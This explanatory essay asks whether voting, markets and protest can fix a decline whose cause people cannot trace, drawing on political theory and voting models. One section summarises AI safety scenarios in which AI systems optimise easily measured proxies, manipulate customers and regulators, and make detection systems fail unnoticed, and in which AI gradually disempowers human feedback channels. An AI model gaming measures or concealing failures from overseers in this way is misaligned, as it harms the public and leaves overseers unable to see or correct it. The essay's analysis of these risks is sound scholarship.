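# Whether elections, markets and protest can correct a decline whose causes nobody can identify

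## Decline that people feel but cannot trace

People often notice that life is getting worse where they live but cannot say who or what is responsible. Philosophers, political scientists and economists have long studied what such people do next, and researchers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently taken up the question. Every society has *feedback channels*, ways for dissatisfaction to change what an institution does, such as voting, buying elsewhere, complaining and protesting. These channels seem to work best when the people using them know what they are objecting to. It is disputed whether they can still bring a remedy when nobody can identify the cause.

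In a hypothetical town, three things have gone wrong over five years. The wait for a routine clinic appointment has grown from one week to six. Rent and groceries cost much more. The warehouse, the town's largest employer, no longer replaces people who leave. Residents have asked why and received answers. The clinic's manager says the regional health authority sets her budget. Officials at the authority say funding is available, but doctors will not move to a town where they cannot find a house. The council's planning officer blames interest rates for the lack of new houses. The supermarket manager blames his suppliers, who blame fuel and freight costs. The warehouse manager says he gets his staffing numbers from head office, which uses a planning program to calculate them. Every one of these answers may be true. After weeks of following them up, a resident still has no clear idea what to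 vote against in the coming council election.

### Why causes become illegible

A cause is *illegible* when the people it harms cannot trace it to an actor, a rule or a decision. This can happen because too many people have contributed to it, because the process is too complex for anyone to follow, or because somebody is hiding it. A measure that removes one of these obstacles may not remove another.

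In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), the political theorist Iris Marion Young describes a harm with many contributors. Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall, has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Flats near her job cost too much, and the bus ride from those she can afford is long, so she spends her savings on a down payment for a car. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work. The landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, as landlords there usually do, but she no longer has the money. She now faces homelessness, though everyone she dealt with acted normally. Young's list of contributors includes renters, home buyers, mortgage lenders, brokers, developers, regulators and transport planners. Someone who buys a converted flat in the city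 centre may well know that purchases like hers push out poorer tenants, but no one can say that her purchase made Sandy's landlord sell. Even complete information about everyone's conduct would not identify a culprit for this kind of harm.

Within a single organisation, this difficulty is called the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), thinks investigators give up on assigning responsibility too soon. He rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because every official involved could use it and nobody would be responsible. Yet he concedes that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, the blame that investigators can fairly assign adds up to less than the damage. His earlier *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) argues that the problem also makes failures harder to correct. This is the part that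 matters to the town, because residents who want shorter waits need to know which decision to change more than they need someone to blame.

Complexity can hide a cause even when there are few contributors. The warehouse's planning program belongs to one company, whose managers may be entirely open about it and still not know why it cut the night shift. In larger systems, effects also feed back on their causes. Young notes that people move to the suburbs because they expect a safer and more comfortable life there. The moves take residents and money out of city neighbourhoods, which then do become less safe. People could truthfully blame the decline on the moves or on the decline itself.

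When a cause is concealed, somebody does know it. The legal sociology paper *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) gives the hypothetical example of a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer without knowing it. It advises researchers to consider whether those responsible for the radiation have manipulated the information. A leaked document or a court order can end concealment in a day, but neither would help Sandy. In practice the obstacles mix, because a firm with something to hide benefits from having many suppliers and a complicated process to point to.

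### Naming, blaming and claiming

Felstiner and colleagues' account of how disputes begin can show where illegibility causes harm. They divide the path from injury to dispute into three steps. *Naming* is recognising that an experience has been injurious. Shipyard workers once took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when they began to see their condition as a problem. *Blaming* turns the injury into a grievance, as when the worker holds his employer or the insulation manufacturer responsible. *Claiming* is asking that party for a remedy. If the party refuses or stalls, there is a dispute. Few injuries become disputes, and most drop out early.

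The town's residents can name the harm, since they know the waits are longer, but they cannot blame anyone or anything for it. The general term for this missing step is *attribution*, which means holding a particular person, group, policy or process responsible for a harm. A harm that nobody notices is a different problem, which calls first for better measurement and falls outside the question here.

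Felstiner and colleagues hold that a person has a grievance only if she thinks someone has wronged her and something might be done about it. Otherwise she has a complaint against no one in particular, such as one about the weather or, perhaps, inflation. Young's argument counts against grouping inflation with the weather, because rising prices, like a housing shortage, come from what people do. Young thinks people tend to treat such harms as misfortunes because they cannot connect them to an agent.

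People may resign themselves to a decline they cannot trace, but they may also blame the wrong person. A grievance is defined by what the injured person believes, so a resident who wrongly blames the clinic's manager still has a grievance and can pursue it as far as she likes. According to the same article, which draws on research in psychology, people are more likely to voice a grievance when they can blame someone else, especially someone who seems to have acted on purpose. If that is right, an explanation that blames someone for deliberate harm will lead to more claims than a true explanation that blames nobody.

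The model fits lawsuits better than elections, because a claimant must name a defendant, while voters can vote and shoppers can switch shops without explaining why. Much of the disagreement is over whether elections and markets also fail when people cannot identify the cause of a decline, or only work clumsily.

### Exit, voice and the figures that institutions watch

The economist Albert Hirschman called the two main responses to decline *exit* and *voice*. Exit is leaving for an alternative, such as by registering with a clinic in the next town. Voice is speaking up to change things, such as by writing to the health authority or joining a march. Exit is less demanding because a person needs to know only that the alternative is better, but, as Hirschman saw, it achieves little when every seller has the same defect. Voice usually requires someone to address and something to ask for.

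Managers and ministers cannot observe directly how well people's lives are going, so they watch a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, such as reported crime for actual crime. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what it stood for. Suppose the town's clinic has to keep recorded waits under two weeks, counted from the day of booking. Its staff can comply by opening the booking line only when they have appointments to give out, which shortens recorded waits without getting patients seen any sooner.

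Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) describes a real case, CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and their officers' activity. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40%. These numbers are rough, since Clarke took them from a podcast. But the case shows how proxies can make a decline harder to trace, because the figures residents would consult to find out what went wrong are often figures that somebody has been working to improve.

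### Two scenarios from AI safety

Clarke was clarifying *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Part I distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because the helper has no quick way to measure progress. Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap between the two kinds of goal, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the ones that score best.

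People try to harness this power with proxies, which over time stop matching what people wanted. Companies that once profited by serving customers start to profit by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Lawmakers come to appear successful at solving problems by weakening the public's ability to perceive them. For a while people notice and make repairs, with better measures and ad hoc restrictions. Then the repairs themselves become too hard for human reasoning, and people hand them to systems that again pursue something easy to measure. People may never all agree at any one moment that things have gone wrong. Much of the public has a "vague sense that something has gone wrong", and there may be large populist pushes for reform, but Christiano expects these generally to fail to achieve their aims. A country that chooses to slow down falls behind economically and militarily. Intellectual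 elites remain genuinely unsure whether things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while.

Clarke attributes part of that uncertainty to uneven evidence. People who think things are fine can cite the figures, which are good because AI systems are optimising them, while people who disagree may have only a feeling to go on. Clarke's closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. Trade with the British made the Māori better off at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, but the British later turned to confiscation and war. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive.

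Christiano's essay is a forecast, and it mentions misdirected populism in one sentence, without an argument. The unstated reason seems to be that people cannot target a cause that is too complex for them to follow. Rohin Shah, commenting under Clarke's post, doubted that AI would make institutions much harder to understand. He expected AI systems to replace individual workers before whole institutions, and to communicate in natural language. Another commenter answered that it is easier to learn why an editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post.

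Christiano's later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, goes further. In it, people judge automated systems only by their results and lose the ability to tell real warnings from bogus ones. At the end, the systems for detecting trouble fail, and no report shows it. By then nobody perceives the harm, so nobody can complain about it through elections, markets or protest.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry more about the channels of correction themselves. The title refers to a scenario in which people gradually lose influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human participation, without any AI system having to seize power. They argue that institutions stay roughly in line with what people want partly because people steer them deliberately, through voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions need people to do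 the work, pay the taxes and staff the army. They suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen institutions without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and payments for labour around 60%, which gives boycotts, strikes and ordinary purchases their force. Once AI can do the work, strikers lose leverage, an industry that people refuse to work in can use AI workers, and human customers control a smaller share of resources. Votes also lose force, because a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to its citizens, as already happens in states that depend on oil revenue. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. Protest has worked partly because governments depend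 on police and soldiers who can refuse orders. An automated security force removes that check, and with enough surveillance a state might shut down unrest before it puts pressure on anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not manage to notice this decline and stop it. Companies that gain economic power can use it to shape policy and public opinion, which puts pressure on the institutions that people would use to rescue the economy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational for whoever made them, and says that humanity has no defined locus of authority. This is Young's case of many contributors, extended to all of humanity. No country has yet run without its people's labour, so the argument rests on incentives and on analogies such as the oil states. Kulveit and colleagues believe that intervention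 is still possible.

### Power and direction

A feedback channel can fail because it lacks power, meaning that institutions can ignore the pressure however well people aim it. It can also fail because it lacks direction, when the pressure is strong enough to move somebody but falls on the wrong person or policy. People easily confuse the two because nothing gets better in either case. As a rough test, if a remedy would follow once everyone learned the true cause, the channel lacked direction.

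Suppose an outdated funding formula at the health authority lengthens the waits in the town. Residents who vote out the council over the waits have used real power on people who cannot change the formula. If they instead understand the formula but the authority can ignore them, they cannot use what they know to change it. Both failures can also occur together. The economist Dan Davies writes about "accountability sinks" in *The Unaccountability Machine*. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes him as saying that a sink has to prevent the feedback of the person affected from changing how the system operates. A passenger who shouts at a gate clerk about a cancelled flight has the wrong person and no power over the airline's schedule.

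Kulveit and colleagues are concerned mostly with power, though they add that government by AI may become too complex for citizens to understand or criticise. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments attending to sectors in visible collapse while slower losses continue. Christiano's populists may, for a time, have the numbers to force a change but not know which change to force, and this lack of knowledge is the problem considered here. Solving it would not resolve Kulveit and colleagues' main concern, because even a well-informed vote has little effect on a government that no longer needs its voters. But people still do most of the work, pay most of the taxes and serve as most of the soldiers, so for now they still have political power.

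There are four positions on what happens when people use elections, markets and protest against a decline whose cause they don't know. The first is that pressure works without a diagnosis, because voters and customers need only punish bad results to give politicians and firms a reason to find the cause themselves. The second is that people with real grievances blame a target, or rally behind a cure, that has little to do with the cause. This is *populist misdirection*, a term that does not imply that all populism is mistaken. The third is that institutions can quiet complaints without changing course, as in Christiano's example of law enforcement that reduces complaints by suppressing them. The fourth is that people can find hidden causes in time through inquiry, reporting and research, as John Dewey hoped a public would when it suffered consequences it had not yet traced.

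## The view that pressure works without a diagnosis

If the first of the four positions is right, the resident who spent weeks asking about the clinic, the rents and the warehouse does not need an answer. Markets offer the clearest example of people responding well to a cause they do not know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek imagines that tin has become scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. He thinks it very significant that the reason does not matter. The price goes up, and manufacturers who know only the price use less tin. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer too, so people who have never bought tin also start to economise. Suppliers who notice a gap fill it from other sources. Tens of thousands of people move in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful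 know the cause. Each needs to know only how much harder tin has become to get, compared with the other things they use.

A buyer of tin can tell from the price how much to economise, and the price also rewards anyone who finds more tin, whereas a ballot paper only lets a voter choose among candidates. Hayek noted that the system works less well as prices grow more rigid. If the town's clinic does not charge its patients, the queue grows when appointments run short, but no price rises to reward anyone for seeing more patients. The residents also want their scarcity to end, while buyers of tin are only adapting to one. For public services, the argument therefore depends on finding some other way to reward people who solve the problem.

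In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), an article for The Economist, the philosopher Karl Popper asked how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He complained that political thinkers from Plato to Marx had instead asked who should rule. He thought the simplest solution was a majority vote to dismiss the government. He claimed only that nobody has invented a better procedure, not that the majority is usually right. People who have lived under a government and felt its effects have at least some qualification to judge it, even if they could not have designed its policies. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), written for Der Spiegel, Popper argued that a government that voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content.

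### Dismissal as a threat

Political scientists have developed this idea as the theory of *retrospective voting*, in which voters reward or punish incumbents for how things went, not for what they promise. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn 1986) credits V. O. Key with the most forceful case for it. Key argued in the 1960s that officials who expect voters to judge their performance will work hard and use their initiative when something unexpected happens between elections. That initiative matters most when the cause of a decline is unknown, because residents who cannot tell officials what to do can still leave them to work it out. Morris Fiorina's *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981) clarified the theory and tested it against evidence from American voters.

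Ferejohn put the idea into mathematical form. In his model, an official first learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how hard to work. The result for voters is his effort multiplied by the conditions. They see only this result, so they cannot tell a lazy official in good times from a hard-working one in bad times. They re-elect him if the result reaches a certain standard and dismiss him otherwise. He does just enough to reach the standard if keeping office is worth the effort, and nothing if it is not.

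Suppose results equal effort multiplied by conditions, conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and keeping office is worth 0.8 units of effort to the official. If voters demand a result of 0.4, he has to supply 0.5 units of effort when conditions are at 0.8, and 0.8 units when they are at 0.5. When conditions are below 0.5, he gives up. Voters therefore get 0.4 half the time, or 0.2 on average. If they demanded 0.7, he would give up in seven cases out of eight, and if they demanded 0.1, he could usually keep office with little effort. Either way, their average would fall below 0.09. So voters have to choose their standard carefully, but they can do this without seeing anything the official does.

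Every politician in this model has the same abilities and wishes, so voters have no reason to expect the next one to be better. Voters gain only from the threat of replacing the incumbent, and a challenger helps them just by being available to take the job.

The model assumes that the official knows the conditions before he acts. Real officials often know more than voters do, but in the town the health authority's staff may be as puzzled as everyone else. The threat of dismissal would give them a reason to investigate but would not make success likely. The official in Ferejohn's model also stops trying when he cannot meet the standard. Anger over a problem that officials believe they cannot solve may therefore produce no extra effort.

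Voters also have to agree on how to measure the incumbent's performance, though not on a diagnosis. Ferejohn considers an electorate in which each person looks only at her own share of what the government provides. The incumbent then needs to satisfy only the majority that demands the least. Anyone left out would do better by asking for less, so people keep lowering their demands until the incumbent can stay in office while providing nothing. If they instead judge the incumbent by an overall measure, such as the average wait across the town, they regain the control that a united electorate would have.

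Popper and Ferejohn reach opposite conclusions about party systems. Popper favoured two large parties, because in a coalition no party is fully responsible and voters get used to holding nobody to account. In Ferejohn's model, competition between two parties weakens voters' control, because a party that loses office can expect to return when its rival fails and so has less to fear from losing. Ferejohn assumes that voters know whom to dismiss, while Popper worried that they might not. In a town where the council, the health authority and national ministers share responsibility for the clinic, Popper's worry comes first, because voters have to know who is responsible before they can use the threat of dismissal.

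*Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) recounts that research on voters began with the argument that their lack of information undermines the case for electoral accountability. But some kinds of information can do harm. In the economist Andrea Prat's *The wrong kind of transparency*, an expert has private evidence about what to do and also wants to look able. If the people judging her can see her decisions as well as the results, she is tempted to ignore her evidence and do what they would expect of an able expert. Her decisions get worse, and her ability becomes harder to judge. For example, a health authority director might reject an odd-looking booking scheme that she has reason to think would work. Prat's result holds only under a certain condition on the expert's evidence, and it concerns ignorance of what officials do, not ignorance of why waits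 are growing. Still, it suggests that voters who look only at results are not always worse off than voters who can also see what officials do.

### Dismissal as a way to find someone better

Politicians differ, and Reed (1994), in *A Retrospective Voting Model With Heterogeneous Politicians*, added such differences to models like Ferejohn's. He found that voters usually face a trade-off between getting the best work out of a given kind of politician and keeping only the best kinds in office. But differences also give voters a second way to gain, because a dismissed politician's replacement may be better even if the threat of dismissal changes nobody's behaviour.

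Suppose an incumbent is equally likely to be good or bad. A bad outcome, such as a rise in clinic waits, occurs in 30% of terms under a good incumbent and in 60% under a bad one. Among 100 good and 100 bad incumbents, 90 will have a bad outcome, and 30 of those 90 will be good. An incumbent with a bad outcome therefore has a one-in-three chance of being good, while an untried replacement from the same pool has a one-in-two chance. By replacing the incumbent, voters cut the risk of another bad outcome from 50% to 45%.

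The voter never needs to know how good incumbents keep waits down. She will often be unfair, since a third of the incumbents she dismisses are good but unlucky. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) restates an influential objection, that elections cannot reliably hold incumbents accountable if voters cannot tell bad luck from bad policy. The calculation partly answers this objection, because a voter who cannot tell them apart in any single case will still gain on average, as long as bad outcomes are more common under bad incumbents.

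If bad outcomes instead occur in 60% of terms whoever governs, 60 of the 100 good incumbents and 60 of the 100 bad ones have a bad outcome. The chance that an incumbent with a bad outcome is good therefore stays at one half. A replacement carries the same 60% risk, so the voter gains nothing by replacing the incumbent, even if she is just as angry and reasons just as carefully.

Pressure without a diagnosis can therefore work only if the outcome depends on which of the available options people choose. Voting out the council doesn't meet this condition when the problem is the health authority's funding formula. Even if residents could elect the authority, their vote wouldn't help if every candidate meant to keep the formula. Shoppers have the same problem when every supermarket buys from the same suppliers.

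This is a difficulty for the view that nobody needs to know the cause, because a voter who knows nothing about it cannot tell which of the two calculations applies to her. She needs to know at least whether the people on the ballot affect waits. A defender can answer that she should replace the incumbent anyway, since she gains in the first case and loses nothing in the second. That is correct if replacing the incumbent has no drawbacks. But the gain in the first case is only five percentage points, so a little disruption could cancel it, and the dismissed incumbent may have been doing something else well.

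### Repeated replacement as a search

The gain is larger over many elections. If voters dismiss an incumbent after every bad outcome and keep him after every good one, good incumbents last three and a third terms on average and bad ones one and two thirds. Good incumbents then govern two thirds of the time, and bad outcomes occur in 40% of terms, compared with 45% if voters chose at random. Defenders can fairly call this a search, but it cannot reduce bad outcomes below 30% of terms, the rate under the best people in the pool.

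*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) analyses such a search when politicians also respond to the threat of dismissal. In the model, some politicians always work for the voters, while opportunists do so only when it benefits them. Voters see an imperfect record of the incumbent's performance and lose little or nothing by replacing him. If the threat of dismissal is too weak to keep opportunists working all the time, the search is certain to succeed. Eventually, voters dismiss every opportunist, and a politician who always works for them earns a reputation that keeps him in office permanently.

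A stronger threat can lead to a worse result. Opportunists may then work from their first day, but the model also allows endless turnover with periods of shirking. In that case, voters dismiss an incumbent whose record suggests he is better than average, because they expect him to slacken soon if he is an opportunist. If the record is right 80% of the time and the burden of effort is half the value of a term in office, the threat is strong enough for either pattern once politicians value the next term at about 71% of the present one. Kartik and colleagues therefore give the defenders considerable support, but not a general guarantee. They assume that the pool contains some good politicians and that performance reflects effort, which is the condition from the worked example. They also don't say how long "eventually" might be.

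So far the voters have been drawing replacements at random, and nobody has been looking for the cause. Defenders expect challengers to look for it. A candidate who works out why the waits have grown can shorten them and hold on to office, so she has a reason to do the research that residents cannot. Popper expected the same of defeated parties. He wrote that after two or three losses in a row, a party's search for new ideas may become frantic, which he considered healthy. His defence of democracy stems largely from his views on scientific method, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Scientists can reject a theory that fails its tests before anyone has a better one, and the failure gives them a reason to look for one. In politics the reward for finding the cause is less reliable. In Ferejohn's model, voters ignore promises because nothing binds a challenger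 to keep them, so they may not be able to tell whether a challenger has the right diagnosis until she has served a term.

The search also needs options that differ. Popper warned that without a strong opposition, voters may keep a bad government because they have reason to think no alternative would be better. In *Democracy as Self-Correction*, the political scientist Ivan Krastev (2017) argues that democracies were never good at preventing mistakes but made them easier to correct, and that they can lose this ability while still holding free elections. He describes countries where voters can change governments but not policies. Crowds in Rome celebrated when Silvio Berlusconi resigned as prime minister in 2011, but Krastev says financial markets and European officials had forced him out and then chose his successor. He also cites a 2012 finding that only 18% of Italians and 15% of Greeks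 thought their vote counted in their own country. The finding measures people's beliefs about their votes, which may have been wrong. If Krastev is right about policy, voters in those countries were searching among options that led to much the same result.

Results have to come quickly enough for people to learn from them. *Critiquing “What failure looks like”*, a reply to Christiano's essay, describes how the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to work out an ideal diet for himself. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. Dantzig could see at once that each answer was absurd and run the program again. Voters wait years for each result. In the worked example, they need four good terms in a row to be 90%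 sure that an incumbent is good, which takes sixteen years if a term lasts four. When a policy takes longer than a term to have its effect, as housing policy often does, voters may dismiss one council for what an earlier one did.

Finally, people must be able to undo a choice that turns out badly. A new council can restore the old rules for building permits, but it may not be able to bring back a warehouse that has closed or doctors who have moved away. Voters who choose a dictatorship cannot correct that mistake at the next election, and Popper held that no majority, however large, should be entitled to abandon the rule of law that allows people to dismiss their government.

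## The view that unexplained anger finds the wrong remedy

The search that defenders of the first position describe should work if the options differ and voters respond to results. But economists have built models that meet both conditions and in which voters still keep returning to a poor remedy. These models are the most precise case for populist misdirection. The voters in them want sensible things and watch what happens, but they attribute results to the wrong causes.

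### When voters leave out a cause

In *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism* (2022), Levy, Razin and Young divide voters into two equally large groups that want the same outcome, such as less crime. "Complex" voters think crime depends on several policies, including policing and youth services, while "simple" voters think only policing matters. The simple view can represent a populist one.

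Suppose public safety, *y*, equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, where *x*₁ is the amount of policing and *x*₂ the amount of youth services. The government can afford any combination for which *x*₁² + *x*₂² = 2. Because of the squares, each further unit of a policy costs more than the last, so the government does best to split its budget. Complex voters, who have learned the true effects, choose one unit of each and get a safety level of 2.

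While a complex government is in office, simple voters see one unit of policing and a safety level of 2. Because they think youth services do nothing, they estimate that each unit of policing produces 2 units of safety, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. They would therefore spend the whole budget on policing, which buys about 1.41 units, and they expect safety to rise to about 2.83. When they win and carry out this plan, safety falls to about 1.41.

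The error also helps simple voters win. Voting takes effort, so people in the model are more likely to vote when they think a victory would make a larger difference. After a long complex government, simple voters expect 2.83 from their own policy and 2 from their opponents', a gap of 0.83. Complex voters expect 2 from their own policy and 1.41 from policing alone, a gap of 0.59. Simple voters therefore turn out in greater numbers and take power.

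While they are in office, no youth services affect safety, so they see 1.41 units of policing produce 1.41 units of safety, and their estimate of policing's effect drifts down towards its true value of 1. If the estimate reached 1, they would see a gap of only 0.41 between the two policies, and complex voters would win. But then the good results of complex government would push the estimate up again.

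Neither group can therefore stay in power permanently. The estimate settles near 1.41, where both groups see a gap of 0.59, and small movements around that point keep changing which group wins. In this example, the simple voters' estimate equals 2 / (1 + their share of time in office), so it can stay near 1.41 only if they govern about 41% of the time. Safety then averages about 1.76, although it could have been 2 throughout.

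Simple views also lead to extreme policies. Simple voters put 1.41 units into policing for every one that complex voters do, because they leave nothing for youth services. They also think policing works better than it does, because they give it credit for what youth services achieved. When the groups agree on several policies, simple voters overestimate all of them by the same factor. This factor is larger when the causes they ignore matter more, but simple voters then govern less of the time. If youth services worked three times as well as policing, simple voters would think policing was more than three times as effective as it is, and would govern about 24% of the time.

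A voter with a simple theory of crime watches governments with a more complex theory spend money on things she considers useless. She may not realise that their theory differs from hers, and may conclude that they are corrupt and are paying off favoured groups. Levy and colleagues connect this to populist anger at elites. In this way, a voter who began with no one to blame could come to blame the government.

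Bad luck speeds up changes of government because it lowers the governing side's confidence in its policy more than it lowers the opposition's. Voters here punish bad results, much as retrospective voters do, and the options on the ballot differ. But they never settle on the better policy, because each change of government also changes the evidence simple voters learn from.

Levy and colleagues see a similar pattern in the United States. Public support for being tough on crime and the growth of imprisonment both fell between 1950 and 1970, rose until the mid-1990s and fell again until 2010. The model could explain this pattern, but so could many other theories, and there were too few swings in those sixty years to tell which is right.

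The weakest assumption is that people never change their model. Once their estimate has settled, simple voters expect safety of 2 whenever they govern and get 1.41. When their opponents govern, they expect 1.41 and get 2. Anyone who wrote down these forecasts would notice that they are always too high under one government and too low under the other. Levy and colleagues call it an open question whether and how people change their models, and reply that simple voters may have no data on policies they consider irrelevant. That is plausible for youth services in another city, but less so when a youth club near them closes.

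The result also depends on how much voters think policy explains. If simple voters allow for an unknown background level of safety that no policy affects, they can attribute their opponents' success to that background level rather than to policing. The cycles then disappear, unless the government's resources vary over time.

Simple voters could also influence policy without winning elections, so looking only at which party won would miss some of their influence. In the basic model, politicians just carry out their supporters' preferred policy. Levy and colleagues conjecture that complex politicians who looked further ahead might hold power permanently, but only by moving their policy far enough to keep simple voters from turning out in large numbers. In the example, these politicians would have to choose more policing than they think best.

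### Credit for a recovery that would have come anyway

Policing does at least reduce crime in that example. In *Placebo Reforms* (2013), the economist Ran Spiegler considers policies that may be *placebo reforms*, which do nothing for the problem but still get credit when conditions happen to improve. The public in his model attributes every change to the most recent intervention, so a policymaker who does nothing gets neither credit nor blame.

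Suppose waits at a clinic vary randomly around six weeks, and in one bad month they reach eight. A manager who launches a new booking scheme that month can expect a six-week wait the next month, and the public will credit her scheme with the improvement. If she had launched it in a month with a four-week wait, the public would have blamed it for the return to six. She therefore gets the most credit by acting when waits are unusually long. Spiegler compares this to prescribing antibiotics for what may be a viral infection. Patients tend to see a doctor after their health has worsened, so many would have improved anyway.

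Policymakers must also consider that their successors, too, will wait for a bad moment to act. Once a successor acts, the public stops crediting the earlier policymaker, whose record therefore tends to end at a low point. This makes policymakers reluctant to act except in worse crises. It also makes them avoid reforms that cause large short-run swings, even when those reforms would bring faster improvement.

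Policymakers can still intervene very often. Suppose that after one real reform, conditions improve by an average of 0.16 units per period, while random swings move them by up to one unit in either direction, with every size of swing equally likely. By Spiegler's formula, policymakers who care mainly about their long-run reputation will intervene in about 40% of periods, whenever the swing is below −0.2, although these later interventions change nothing.

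The same rule can discourage a reform that works. Spiegler imagines a chief of police who believes that a large reorganisation will reduce crime in the long run, though crime might rise temporarily first. He would take the blame for the rise, and his successor would get the credit for the eventual fall. A public that rewards well-timed gestures may therefore also miss out on reforms that take time to work.

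However, this argument depends on the problem easing after the reform. Waits in the town have been growing for years, and if that trend continues, they will keep growing after any scheme that does nothing. By the public's own rule, the manager who launched the scheme will get the blame. Placebo reforms should appear to work best on problems that come and go, such as crime waves and seasonal illness. In a long decline, they could still appear to work after an unusually bad month, but only until the decline outweighed the recovery from that month.

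Spiegler also considers a crisis that deepens unless someone acts successfully. Under certain conditions, every policymaker waits until the crisis reaches its lowest point, fearing that if they act sooner, the next policymaker will do nothing and they will be blamed when the crisis deepens. He admits that his rule is less plausible here, because a public that understood the situation would punish policymakers for doing nothing. Real voters also don't always reward an improvement that follows a reform. In *The Politics of Public Service Reform*, Sandholtz (2025) found that a reform that significantly improved schools reduced the governing party's share of the presidential vote by 2.1 percentage points, and that the losses were greatest where teachers withdrew most from politics.

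### Stories that offer hope

People who are angry about a decline usually hear several explanations for it. Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, treat a political narrative as a chain or network of causes and ask which narratives win support. In one of their examples, trade policy affects imports from China, which in turn affect manufacturing jobs. People who accept this narrative check each link against past data and then join the links. If technological change actually drives job numbers, the link between imports and jobs may be only a correlation, and restricting trade will not bring the jobs back.

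True statistics can make such a story convincing. To adapt their foreign policy example, suppose trade was open in 50 of the past 100 years and restricted in the other 50, and jobs were plentiful in 25 years of each kind, so trade policy made no difference to jobs. Suppose also that imports were high only in the 25 years when trade was open and jobs were scarce. Jobs were then plentiful in 50 of the 75 years with low imports, or two thirds, and in none of the 25 years with high imports.

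Someone who believes the story reasons that restrictions keep imports low and that jobs are plentiful in two thirds of low-import years, so she expects plentiful jobs in 67% of years under restrictions. Under open trade, imports are low only half the time, so she expects plentiful jobs in 33% of years. Both figures should be 50%. She could find this out by comparing jobs under the two policies directly, but she is looking at imports.

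An advocate of open trade can misuse the same record. He assumes that events abroad determine the level of imports, and notes that jobs were plentiful in all 25 years of open trade and low imports. Since imports were low in 75 of the 100 years, he expects open trade to bring plentiful jobs 75% of the time. He overlooks that imports were low in every year of restrictions but in only half the years of open trade.

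Eliaz and Spiegler assume that people choose the combination of story and policy that promises them the most. One person has almost no influence over trade policy, so she loses little by believing something comforting about it. If this is right, people are less likely to accept an explanation that offers no remedy, even when it is true. In a later model, presented in *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (2026), they argue that news outlets have a reason to supply false but hopeful stories to keep their audiences engaged.

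A hopeful story need not drive out its rivals, because each story can become more attractive as the others spread. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) illustrates this with masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. When most people wear masks, cases are low, and the claim that masks do nothing becomes attractive because, if it were true, people could have few cases without the bother. When few people wear them, cases are high, and people are drawn to the belief that masks work because it gives them a way to bring cases down.

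The evidence on this is mixed. According to *Competing Narratives and Belief Cycles* (2023), many Americans switched between correct and incorrect beliefs about preventive behaviour in the pandemic as their sense of the risk changed and they met conflicting information. This counts against the assumption that people never change their model, though people who switch back and forth are not steadily learning the truth. Ambuehl and colleagues report that Ambuehl and Thysen tested the assumption about hope directly and found little support for it. Most of their subjects tried to make the worst possible outcome as good as they could. People who choose this way may still accept a false story, but not because it promises the best outcome.

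### Stories that hold a coalition together

A story can also win because of the people it brings together. In *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2025), Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler describe a society of several groups that all want a public good, such as working services, but differ in how much they like the policies that might produce it. A group supports a party more when it likes the party's policy more and when the party's story makes a good result seem more likely. The party with the most support governs.

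In their two-party example, services can work only if taxes are high. Supporters of both parties prefer low taxes, but those of the "big government" party mind high taxes less. Three kinds of story survive. In a true story, results depend on policy, and in a denial story they depend on outside forces. In a tribal story, they depend on who is in power, and policy is left out.

The big government party starts in power with high taxes and a true story, and services often work well. After some years, its rival claims that services depend on outside forces and offers low taxes. People are used to good services and expect them to continue, so the rival wins. Services then deteriorate, and the rival's story becomes less convincing. The big government party returns to power with a tribal story, correctly saying that services were better when it governed. But this time it keeps taxes low, because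 its supporters prefer that. Its reputation declines until only the true story can attract enough support, and taxes go up again.

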